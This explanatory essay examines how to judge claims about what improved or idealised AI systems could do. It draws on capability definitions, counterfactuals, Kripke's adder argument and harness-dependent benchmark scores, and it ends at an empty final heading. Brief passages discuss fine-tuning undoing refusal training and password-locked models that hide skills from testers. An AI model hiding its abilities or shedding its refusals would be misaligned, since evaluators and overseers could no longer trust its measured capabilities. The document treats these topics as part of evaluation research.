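# How to judge claims about what a stronger or idealised AI system could do

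## What a claim about a stronger AI system says

People often describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do if it were better. Suppose a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, fails to fix a software bug, and someone says the model could do it with better tools. The speaker is making a claim about a system nobody has run, based on how a weaker one behaved. Engineers reason this way when they choose what to build next, and safety researchers do so when they estimate what a model might do if someone misused it. Critics of the technology make the opposite claim, that no improvement would help.

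The remark is too vague to check as it stands. "Better tools" might mean a way to run the software and read its error messages, a search engine, or a file for notes. Engineers call such surrounding software a harness. The speaker also hasn't said whether the model gets one attempt or fifty, whether an expert may write its instructions, or whether the developer may first train it further on similar repairs (fine-tuning). Some limit on the help must stay fixed, because if a person may point to the faulty line and dictate the correction, the claim is true of almost any model and not worth making.

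Part of the trouble is the word "model". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function at its core, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that might come next. They count everything else as background conditions, including the rule that picks a token from the scores, the wording of the prompt, and the filters that a company puts around its product. They admit that the boundary is largely a convention, and suggest drawing it around whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test. A new prompt then doesn't change the model, but fine-tuning alters the function and so produces a different model. On their view, an elaborate enough harness also produces a different model, so a claim about what a system could do with better tools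 can turn out to be about a different system.

### Better use, a larger successor, an ideal limit

The sentence "language models could multiply twenty-digit numbers" may mean any of three things. It may mean that an existing model would succeed if it had room to write out the intermediate steps. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same, and anyone with access to the model can run the test. It may mean that a future model with more parameters and more training would succeed. Nobody can run that model yet, so the evidence has to come from smaller models and the trend among them. Or it may refer to an ideal machine with unlimited memory that never makes mistakes. No such machine will exist. A definition or a proof may support the claim, but that leaves open how far the result applies to machines with limits.

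Fine-tuning is an intermediate case between using the same model better and building a successor. Harding and Sharadin treat the tuned model as new because they think adjusting a model differs only in degree from training another one that starts from its parameters. They add that if a skill emerges after very little tuning, relative to the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

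### What makes a counterfactual true

Philosophers call a claim about what would happen if something were different a counterfactual. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known account of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s, using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that, on their account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the worlds where A happens that are most similar to the actual world. Suppose a dry match is lying on a table. If someone had struck it, it would have lit, because the most similar worlds in which someone strikes it still have oxygen in the room. If someone had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have lit. These claims don't contradict each other because they are about different worlds.

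Whether the claim is true then depends on what "most similar" means. Lewis first took it to mean ordinary overall resemblance. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that this makes "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" false, though it seems true, because a world in which he presses it and a short circuit prevents the holocaust resembles ours far more closely than a world in ruins. Lewis replied by ranking the kinds of similarity, putting the avoidance of large breaches of natural law first and a long stretch of exactly matching history second. Counterexamples to this ranking followed. Some later theories drop similarity and instead hold fixed every fact except the one that changes and those that depend on it.

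The same difficulty affects "a model ten times larger could do it". A model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same text by the same methods, is one thing. What a company would actually produce if it decided to build at that scale is another, because the company would probably collect more data and revise its methods too. Both are reasonable readings, and a trend in past models may support one of them without supporting the other. (Some philosophers, following Saul Kripke, doubt that claims about idealised machines have any definite truth for anyone to know.)

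### Succeeding if it tried

Saying that a system could do something is also a claim about its ability. Philosophers usually start from the conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out. On this analysis, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to machines. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried. More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions in which, across many instances of the task, the model's output is a success whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was working at the task.

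Each part of the definition prevents a mistake. The reliability requirement keeps lucky answers from counting as ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and draws every token at random. It will eventually give the right answer to any question, but nobody would say it knows arithmetic. The phrase "some set of background conditions" allows for models that fail under one prompt and succeed under another, much as an expert on vases may misjudge a forgery in bad light and still be an expert.

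The unusual clause about trying does not assume that the model has a mind or a will. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The answer is correct, but the model has not added anything. Harding and Sharadin propose a test that needs only inputs and outputs. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the question becomes 24 + 34, and should stay the same when the wording becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to say 57 fails the first check, and a model told to name a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. Evaluators can discard the outputs that fail and measure success on the rest.

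Real cases resemble these toy ones. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. Researchers traced much of the score to crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and BERT did worse on examples built to defeat those rules. GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish between two capabilities that produce the same behaviour everywhere, and that for tasks such as translation, almost any change to the wording changes the task itself. For such cases they recommend examining the model's internal computation.

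The analysis is most useful where a model refuses. Developers commonly fine-tune models on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a model trained this way will usually decline to write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that the training mostly changes how often the model tries, and that it would still succeed if it tried. If a filter instead blocks every hateful output, the model keeps its general ability to write hate speech but can't use it in that product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction with a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve, but she can't serve there and then.

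An objection that Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised in the 1960s threatens this analysis. In Lehrer's example, a man has a pathological aversion to red candy. He would get a piece from the bowl if he tried to take one, but his aversion prevents him from trying. The conditional is true, yet he seems unable to take the candy. Adding a requirement that he be able to try brings back the word "able", which the analysis was meant to explain. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that theories which define an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying inherit some of the same problems.

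The machine version of the man with the candy is a model whose RLHF has worked perfectly, so that no prompt, however hostile, gets it to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that such a model cannot produce it. The conditional, that the model would succeed if it tried, may still be true, though Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether it has a definite truth value when "trying" means so little. They suggest a repair from work on human agents, which is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to the result. Availability depends on how probable the relevant outputs are. This gives the intuitive verdict, but because probabilities come in degrees, the line between a model that cannot and one that almost never does becomes a matter of choice. The verdict also covers only the model as trained. A little further tuning undoes current RLHF, and someone worried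 about misuse will care about the resulting model.

### Why "can" is easier to establish than "cannot"

Under this definition, a model can do a task if there is at least one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries, and it cannot if there are none. An evaluator can therefore show that a model has an ability by finding one prompt that reliably works, but a thousand failed prompts don't prove that the model lacks it. Harding and Sharadin sensibly recommend that evaluators try several sets of conditions, but a model that fails in all of those might succeed in others.

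The untried conditions matter in practice. Harding and Sharadin list changes that have raised a model's scores without altering the model: worked examples in the prompt, an instruction to reason step by step, a different rule for choosing tokens, and a different way of splitting the input into tokens, which helped on a well-known set of abstract puzzles. They suggest that worked examples help partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task, whereas step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success once it does. Researchers call the search for such improvements elicitation, and experiments have measured how much it improves performance.

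A single success may be luck, so its value as evidence depends on how easily chance could produce it. Someone who picks a whole number from 50 to 60 at random will hit 57 one time in eleven, so one correct answer to a short sum is poor evidence of ability. If UNIFORM drew from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular answer of twenty tokens would be about one in 10^94. A long, correct and original proof is therefore very strong evidence, provided that nothing like it was in the training data. Under that condition, a test result gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

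An upper bound is a claim that a model can do no more than a stated amount, so it has to cover conditions that nobody has tried. Repeated failure supports such a claim, more strongly the more skilled and varied the attempts are. But the case remains inductive unless someone can show from the model's structure that no prompt or tool would help. A report that a model "can do" 40 per cent of a set of tasks therefore usually gives a lower bound, even where readers take it for an upper bound.

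### Predicting the win without the moves

Even skilful testing applies only to systems that exist. If a system is more intelligent than the people judging it, they also seem unable to work out what it would think of, just as an author cannot work out what a cleverer character would think of. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem early in his career, when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

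*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, accepts that an observer can't predict a smarter agent's exact choices but argues that the observer may still be able to predict their results. It uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they couldn't predict every move, but they could predict that it would beat most opponents. As a program gets stronger, an observer can be more confident about how the game will end, despite being less sure of the program's next move.

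A thought experiment shows that predicting a system's moves is separate from predicting the outcome. Suppose an observer gives a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make in a position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its move by lottery from exactly those probabilities. The observer expects the same thing from both programs on any single turn, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and thinks RandomBlue may well be beatable. If RandomBlue makes an odd move, it is probably a blunder, because the lottery has picked a move that the observer rightly thought poor. An odd move from Deep Blue should worry the observer, since the program chose it over all the alternatives and has probably calculated something the observer missed. The observer can expect the same moves on each turn but different results because no human can compute where a whole sequence of moves leads.

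Predicting that a chess machine will win requires knowledge that is easy to overlook. The observer knows the machine's goal, because the programmers built it to win. The observer also has grounds for thinking that it pursues the goal well, either from its past games or from an understanding of how it searches. The opponent must also be weaker. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, the observer knows the goal and the record just as well but can't predict the winner. Finally, superior skill must be able to affect the result. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. An imagined successor has no record, so anyone who predicts its success has to rely on its predecessors' record and argue that it also applies to the successor.

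The same entry contains a warning for people who claim that a stronger system would fail. Someone in the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know the physics that makes it work. A critic who concludes that every route to a goal is blocked has likewise examined only the routes they can think of.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. Someone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The argument depends on the step from predicting a decision to being able to make it. A reader commenting under Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects to the chess version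 of the argument that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and so arrive at every move. The reader concedes that this would take too long to be feasible. For a system that nobody has built, there is also no program to work through. The proof is therefore best read as a limit on unaided prediction of every step.

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that Deep Blue's makers knew it would play to win. He disagrees with the optimists about how useful such knowledge is. Nick Bostrom, whom he quotes, suggested that we could predict broadly what a world run by superintelligent systems would be like from the values of their creators. Michael Nielsen argued that physical law at least rules out some futures. Yampolskiy replies that there are many ways to reach any goal, most of them with harmful side effects, so people need to know much more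 than the goal. He adds that outside games, designers may be able to state the goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better. He concludes that AI can be made safer but not completely safe.

His argument does little to weaken predictions like the one Deep Blue's programmers made, because a chess move has no consequences beyond the board and only the result counts. It is a much stronger objection to the inference that, because a system would achieve its goal, we know what would happen if we ran it.

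## Kripke's adding machine and the objection to idealised conditions

In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke published *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, which contains the best-known argument against predicting what a system would do if it were enlarged. Addition looks like the easiest case for such predictions. Arithmetic fixes the right answer to every sum, and a calculator that adds ten-digit numbers seems to need only more memory and a wider display to add twenty-digit ones. Kripke drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and did not endorse it.

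### The finite adder

Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes his example of a speaker who has never dealt with numbers above 57 and now answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, suggesting that she has always used "plus" to mean "quaddition", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both addition and quaddition. The suggestion is absurd, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false.

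An obvious candidate is how she would have answered. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125, so she was adding. Kripke replied that she will die one day and can hold only so much in her head, so some numbers are too large for her to add. The sceptic can redefine quaddition to agree with addition on every pair she could manage and to give 5 for every other pair. Everything she has done or would do then fits both functions. Philosophers call this the finitude problem.

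To rule out the new quaddition, her defender has to say what she would answer if she had no such limits. Kripke considered this reply by imagining his brain stuffed with extra matter and his life prolonged enough to finish the sum. He objected that nobody has any idea what would happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes his conclusion that the experiment might drive him insane or make him follow a rule like quaddition, and that "the outcome really is obviously indeterminate".

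Kripke gave a parallel argument about machines, because someone might hope that a calculator embodies addition in a way a person does not. DeLancey, in *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*, divides it into two points, that a machine is finite and that it can break. The first is the finitude problem again. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explains the second. Suppose a calculator returns 5 for a sum larger than any it has handled before. Whether this is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, and that is exactly what the sceptic disputes. Kripke thought the designer's intentions could settle the matter, but then the physical machine doesn't settle it alone.

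### 200 + 100 on an 8-bit adder

For example, an 8-bit adder, a small electronic circuit, stores each number as eight binary digits, so the largest number it can hold is 255. In binary, 200 is 11001000 and 100 is 01100100. Their sum, 300, is 100101100, which has nine digits. The adder drops the leading 1, which is worth 256, and returns 00101100, or 44.

Whether an eight-bit adding machine that returns 44 instead of 300 would return 300 with more memory depends on how the memory is added. One engineer might widen the registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation, to sixteen bits, along with the circuits that work on them. The machine would then return 300. Another engineer might add storage for much larger numbers but leave the arithmetic unit unchanged. That unit would still drop the ninth binary digit, so the machine would still return 44. Both machines give the same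 answers as the original for the 32,896 pairs of inputs that add up to less than 256, so no test on those pairs can show which of them does "the same thing, only bigger".

Testing the original on larger sums is only of limited help, because its answer of 44 can be read in two ways. It may be a failed attempt at 300, or it may be the correct answer in addition modulo 256, where totals wrap round to zero at 256 like the hours on a clock. Programmers use this kind of arithmetic deliberately, so it is much less contrived than quaddition. If the original machine was computing it all along, then the machine with extra storage is the faithful enlargement, and the sixteen-bit machine computes a different function.

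It is easy to confuse the objection that we cannot know what the enlarged system would do with the objection that there is no fact about what it would do. The adder raises only the second. Anyone with the circuit diagrams can work out what each enlarged machine would return, but "what the adder would return with more memory" has no single answer until someone chooses an enlargement. The brain raises both objections. Nobody has said which enlargement they mean, and even if they did, nobody understands brains well enough to work out the result.

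The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* present the mature form of Kripke's argument as a denial that the speaker has any dispositions about the huge numbers. His scornful remarks about science fiction sound more like a complaint about ignorance. The best-known reply to Kripke answers only that complaint, so it doesn't address the mature argument.

### "Enhanced so that it succeeds"

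We cannot define a properly enlarged adder as one that returns 300. Guardo (2012) explains why in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*. If ideal conditions are defined as those in which the speaker gives the right answer, the account is circular, because it was meant to explain what makes an answer right. The claim is also empty as a prediction, since even a doorbell would return 300 if someone rebuilt it until it did.

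Kripke thought his opponents could not avoid this objection. If they described the ideal conditions in physical terms, as more brain matter and a longer life, they would not know the outcome. If they said instead that the speaker has whatever she needs to carry out her intentions about large numbers, the outcome would be certain, but only because they had assumed that she intends to add, which the sceptic denies.

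Guardo points out that Kripke never proved that these are the only options. Kripke said that a little experimentation would show how futile it is to look for another, but for the adder, at least, another is easy to find. "Sixteen-bit registers and an arithmetic unit in which each stage passes its carry to the next" describes wiring without mentioning right answers, so it leaves open whether a machine wired that way adds correctly.

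Jared Warren attempted something similar for people in 2020. He defined normal situations as those in which a person is clear-headed, and not drunk, exhausted or affected by mind-altering chemicals in the air. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that someone in these situations might still mean a function other than addition and give the sum by mistake. This is a serious objection to a theory of meaning, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to predict the answers, as people usually do with machines.

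### Fodor's comparison with ideal gases

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, answered Kripke by appealing to ordinary scientific practice. He held that people with unbounded memory could, other things being equal, compute the sum of any two numbers. *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws* (Kowalenko, 2008) sets out Fodor's defence, which uses the ideal gas law as an example. The law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Real molecules attract one another through electrical forces, and nobody knows what a universe without those forces would be like, yet physicists accept the law. Fodor concluded that we can accept a claim about ideal conditions without knowing everything else that would be true in them.

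Boghossian (1989) agreed with him on this point in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, an influential survey of the debate. We may claim to know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, even though we can't describe the rest of the ideal world. Kowalenko's more everyday example, from the time he was writing, is that someone could have good reason to believe Hillary Clinton would raise taxes if she became president, without being able to say what else she would do.

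Kripke asked how anyone could tell what would happen to an enlarged brain. The reply is right that this seems to demand too much if it requires a full account. But we do need to know that the enlarged brain would produce sums, and the comparison with the gas law doesn't show that we know this. Physicists have other reasons to trust the gas law, and Martin Kusch, who defended Kripke in 2005, argued that Fodor's law has no similar support. The gas law belongs to a developed theory of molecules in motion, and real gases come close to obeying it. Physicists can also make it more accurate by putting back what they left out, as van der Waals's equation does with the attraction between molecules. Fodor's law belongs to no established theory, and no experiment could come near its predictions, because almost all numbers are far too large for anyone to add.

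Kowalenko replies that Kusch's tests are too strict. If every idealised law had to belong to an existing theory, nobody could discover a law in a new field. Kowalenko also argues that adding realistic detail doesn't always improve a prediction, and borrows an example from the philosopher Ronald Laymon, in which a hundred forces act on a particle along one line. The first ninety-nine are equal in strength and alternate in direction, and the last is twice as strong. A scientist who discovers them one at a time has a more realistic description at every step, but her running total only switches between one unit and zero until she adds the hundredth force and reaches the true value. In Kowalenko's view, many idealisations are meant to isolate one real cause among several, and can do so without predicting what happens when all the causes act together. Cheng (2009), in *Semantic Dispositionalism,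 Idealization, and Ceteris Paribus Clauses*, also answers Kusch, arguing that theories like Fodor's idealise in much the same way as the sciences do.

These replies show that a legitimate idealisation may fail Kusch's tests, but a bad one would fail them too, so the replies don't establish that Fodor's is legitimate. To support Fodor's idealisation, someone has to show that a person's grasp of addition is a separate cause and that memory only interferes with it.

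### Evidence that memory is a separate part

Kowalenko looks for this support in psychology. In one study, young adults got about 1 per cent of single-digit additions wrong over 1,600 trials. In another, people got 18 per cent of problems wrong when adding three small numbers, and 28 per cent when the numbers had two digits. Kripke's sceptic could say that people are correctly computing some odd function that departs from addition as the numbers grow. Kowalenko thinks it far more plausible that they are trying to add and running out of working memory, the limited store that holds information during a task.

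Kowalenko has independent evidence about that store. People respond more slowly when a second task competes for it. Children take longer over sums than adults do, and one study found that younger subjects were slower but no less accurate. Other data suggest that better short-term memory explains more of the improvement with age than better arithmetical processing does. So memory seems to vary while the understanding of addition stays the same. He admits that enlarging one part of a system can wreck the rest, just as heating a car's spark plugs to a million degrees wouldn't make the car go faster. But he thinks limited memory is more like a speed limiter on an engine that is already powerful enough to go faster.

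This is the right sort of evidence because it concerns the parts of the system and what happens when one of them changes. It gives good reason to think that a person with a somewhat better memory could add somewhat longer numbers. But it covers a very small range. The difference between a child's memory and an adult's is tiny compared with the difference between an adult's and an unlimited one, and the error rates come from three kinds of problem in two studies. Kowalenko extrapolates beyond this range by inference to the best explanation, but concedes that nobody knows what else would happen if memory grew enormously.

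The same method leads to a different conclusion about the 8-bit adder. When people get long sums wrong, their mistakes vary, and Kowalenko reports that researchers who study the patterns have found no reason to suspect that people are computing a different function. The adder always makes the same mistake, giving an answer 256 too small whenever the total exceeds 255. An observer who knew nothing about the wiring should therefore conclude that the machine adds modulo 256, and should not expect extra storage alone to make it produce 300.

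The claim can't be defended by appealing to simplicity either. The philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1983 that addition is a more natural thing to intend than quaddition, which is "worse by a disjunction" because its rule needs an "otherwise". This counts against quaddition but not against addition modulo 256, a simple function that mathematicians study for its own sake. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* treats the finitude problem as a form of the old doubt about induction, whether unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. The comparison suits a machine that stays the same while its owner tries new sums. Enlarging the machine is a further step, because the prediction is then about a machine that is not quite the same as the one that produced the evidence.

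### Whether the original has the ability

Even if an enlarged person or machine would add correctly, it doesn't follow that the present one already has the ability. Boghossian pointed out that a tortoise would overtake a hare under ideal conditions, if those included being much bigger and faster, but nobody would credit an ordinary tortoise with that ability. Only some idealisations are permissible, and he admitted that nobody had a systematic account of which. In 1989 he thought it was up to Kripke to show that adding memory was impermissible.

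According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Boghossian had taken the opposite view by 2015. A glass on Earth would also break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, and we can imagine this without changing the glass. But to imagine a person adding numbers of any size, we may have to give her a brain as big as the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion now. The encyclopedia's notes add that, on the closest-world account of counterfactuals, no world near enough to ours contains such a brain.

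Others had tried to defend the claim that people have the ability now by comparing a bad memory to packing material inside a glass. The packed glass is still fragile, although it won't break when struck. C. B. Martin and John Heil suggested in 1998 that human limits may interfere with a disposition to add in a similar way. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reply that this works only if the interference is external or temporary. Joon, who is lactose intolerant, remains so when he takes an enzyme with his milk. Jim isn't lactose intolerant, because his body makes the enzyme naturally. Similarly, a drunk person may keep the disposition to add, since she will sober up, but the inability to hold twenty-digit numbers in one's head is permanent and part of the person. On this view, people with this limit have no disposition to add such numbers in their heads, and the 8-bit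 adder has no disposition to return 300.

Handfield and Bird also consider the suggestion that the ability belongs to a part. On this view, the processor in a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can add any two numbers, and only the display and memory need upgrading. They find this incomplete. A processor adds long numbers a digit at a time and carries where necessary, so without memory it may not be adding long numbers at all. A defender of the view also has to explain why the processor alone, rather than the processor together with its limited memory, determines what the whole calculator is disposed to do. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. They think it may have a solution, perhaps in terms of biological function, but say that no defender of the view has begun to supply one.

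A third enlargement of the 8-bit adder shows how hard the choice can be. It keeps the same arithmetic unit but saves the ninth digit instead of discarding it, and adds a short program that uses the unit twice. The first pass adds 200 and 100 and gives 44 with 1 to carry. The second pass adds the carry to the upper halves of the two numbers, which are both zero, and gives 1. Since that 1 stands for 256, the total is 300. Early home computers with 8-bit processors added large numbers this way. A manufacturer's drawings may settle whether a computer's arithmetic unit had this ability from the start or the program added it, but nobody drew plans for the parts of a brain or a trained neural network.

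Guardo traces the confusion to an ambiguity in the sentence "She is disposed to give the sum in ideal conditions." It may mean that she now has a disposition that would show itself in those conditions, or that she would acquire the disposition in those conditions. He argues that the first reading requires her to have some relevant property now, since a thing's dispositions depend on what it is currently like. If that property is a state of a vastly strengthened brain, no human being has ever had it.

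An opponent could answer that the ordinary brain has the property and that the extra matter is only part of the favourable conditions. Guardo replies with the example of an old radio that is switched off and tuned to one wavelength. Most people would deny that it is disposed to receive a different wavelength when someone turns it on. But if retuning could count as part of the ideal conditions, we would have to say that it has this disposition. Guardo also doubts that any state of an ordinary brain would survive such an enlargement, which he thinks would be nothing like connecting a printer to a computer. He calls this part of his case highly speculative.

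Guardo and Kowalenko disagree about whether adding memory reveals an ability the system already had or creates a new one. Evidence could in principle settle this by showing whether the extra memory leaves the adding mechanism as it was or requires rebuilding it. Kowalenko's studies support the view that the ability was already there for the modest changes of childhood, but they provide little evidence about a brain the size of a universe. Even if Guardo is right, he has refuted only the claim about the present system. He allows that a person in ideal conditions might well have the disposition, which may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to build the enlarged machine.

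### Hájek's doubt about "would"

The philosopher Alan Hájek raises a more general difficulty in his long-discussed manuscript *Most Counterfactuals Are False*. If nobody tosses a fair coin, it is false that it would have landed heads if tossed, because it might have landed tails. Hájek argues that nearly everything involves some chance, as the coin toss does. According to quantum mechanics, a cup has a tiny chance of flying sideways when someone lets go of it. Because it might not fall, it is false that it would. The same reasoning applies to the sixteen-bit adder, since a stray particle could flip one of its stored digits.

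Lewis had tried to block such conclusions by counting worlds with freakish coincidences as less similar to ours. A simpler reply, which Hájek himself accepts, is to include the probability in the claim. The cup would very probably fall, and people can plan around that. Similarly, an engineer needs to claim only that the adder would return 300 with a probability extremely close to one. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability already requires reliable success rather than certainty.

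Adding "probably" doesn't make every claim about enlarged systems true, though. Suppose a system gets each digit of a sum right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. It will get a whole ten-digit answer right about 99 per cent of the time, a thousand-digit answer about 37 per cent of the time, and a ten-thousand-digit answer about once in 22,000 attempts. However much memory the system has, it will probably get long enough sums wrong, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of digits. The claim that it would probably add any two numbers correctly therefore holds only up to some length, or with a further assumption about how the system finds and corrects its mistakes.

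Hájek also points out that the "if" part of a counterfactual is often too vague to fix an outcome. This problem is severe for the adder. With more memory it might return 300 or 44, depending on what the speaker had in mind, and no law of physics gives a probability for that.

### What a claimant has to specify

A careful engineer could claim that if someone replaced the adder's registers and arithmetic unit with sixteen-bit versions, in which each stage passes its carry to the next, the machine would almost certainly return the correct total for any two numbers that add up to less than 65,536. She names the parts that change, so the claim is about a definite machine. She describes the wiring without stipulating that it adds correctly, so the claim could be false, and the circuit diagram gives her a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on the old machine's record. The words "almost certainly"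 and the upper limit allow for random faults. Her claim doesn't cover what the original 8-bit machine could already do. To extend it that far, she would have to identify something both machines share and explain why that feature, rather than the part that drops the ninth digit, determines what the original was doing.

Few people who make claims about AI systems can give so much detail, but they can say what changes and what stays the same. If a language model can multiply twenty-digit numbers when given room to write out its working, that is good evidence of something the model already had. If only a larger successor can do it, that shows what the successor can do. Anyone who predicts such a success needs a reason to think that the process that produced the smaller model's answers will also operate in the larger one.

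## The same model under better testing conditions

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two scores for it, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The model and the set of puzzles were the same, but ARC Prize had run the model in two different harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers kept only games that at least two members of the public had completed without having seen them before. To score a level, they divide the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result. An AI that takes 20 actions where people took 10 earns 25 per cent for the level. Because extra actions lower the score, Astra's 62.7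 per cent is not the share of levels it finished.

### Astra's two scores

Models like Astra write out private reasoning before they act. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, this reasoning does not carry over to the next move, and the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the record gets too long, the harness shortens it, a step called compaction.

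ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different reasoning-effort settings, max and high, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points at every setting and is 80 points at low. More thinking mostly improved scores in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter than it did in the Standard harness at full effort. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less than the 62.7 per cent run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. In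 the Standard harness, Astra mainly lacked a memory of what it had already worked out.

OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff read some of Sol's attempts and saw it working out each game afresh on every move. It had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

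These changes make it easy to compare the wrong numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on that harness, 62.7 per cent. That is still a huge improvement, but readers of those reports would have credited the new model with the entire rise from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent.

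### Which score describes the model

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by saying that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The nonprofit also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ARC Prize gave a similar answer to OpenAI's complaint in July, saying that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

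The designers had good reason to distrust special harnesses. Before the launch, they hired researchers to build harnesses based on three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0 on another. The high score depended on strategies that people had built into the software, and those strategies didn't transfer. The designers also released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, so the model inside it contributes nothing to the score.

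If "better conditions" meant whatever conditions make the model pass, the claim would be as circular as the one about the enlarged adder. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests a workable limit for prompts, that a prompt must not itself provide the skill. If the task is to translate single words from French, a tester may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary.

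The Provider Adapter passes this test because it gives the model only its own earlier thoughts, and human players keep theirs too. Someone who works out on the third move that a certain tile opens a door still knows it on the fourth. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to put people and machines through the same procedure, but the Standard harness puts the model at a disadvantage in access to earlier thoughts. It does let the model keep written notes, which the human testers could not do.

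TNW objects that the 99.9 per cent score came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But the Standard harness is also an assembled system, in which somebody chose the prompt and decided what the model would forget, and TNW notes that any developer can use the features in the adapter. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, one suitable set of conditions is enough, so the higher figure is the better evidence of what Astra can do. The lower figure is more useful for comparing models from different companies, and it also measures how well Astra decides what to write down before it forgets everything else.

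Neither figure shows that Astra is an AGI, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most real work lacks.

### Hidden skills that testers try to recover

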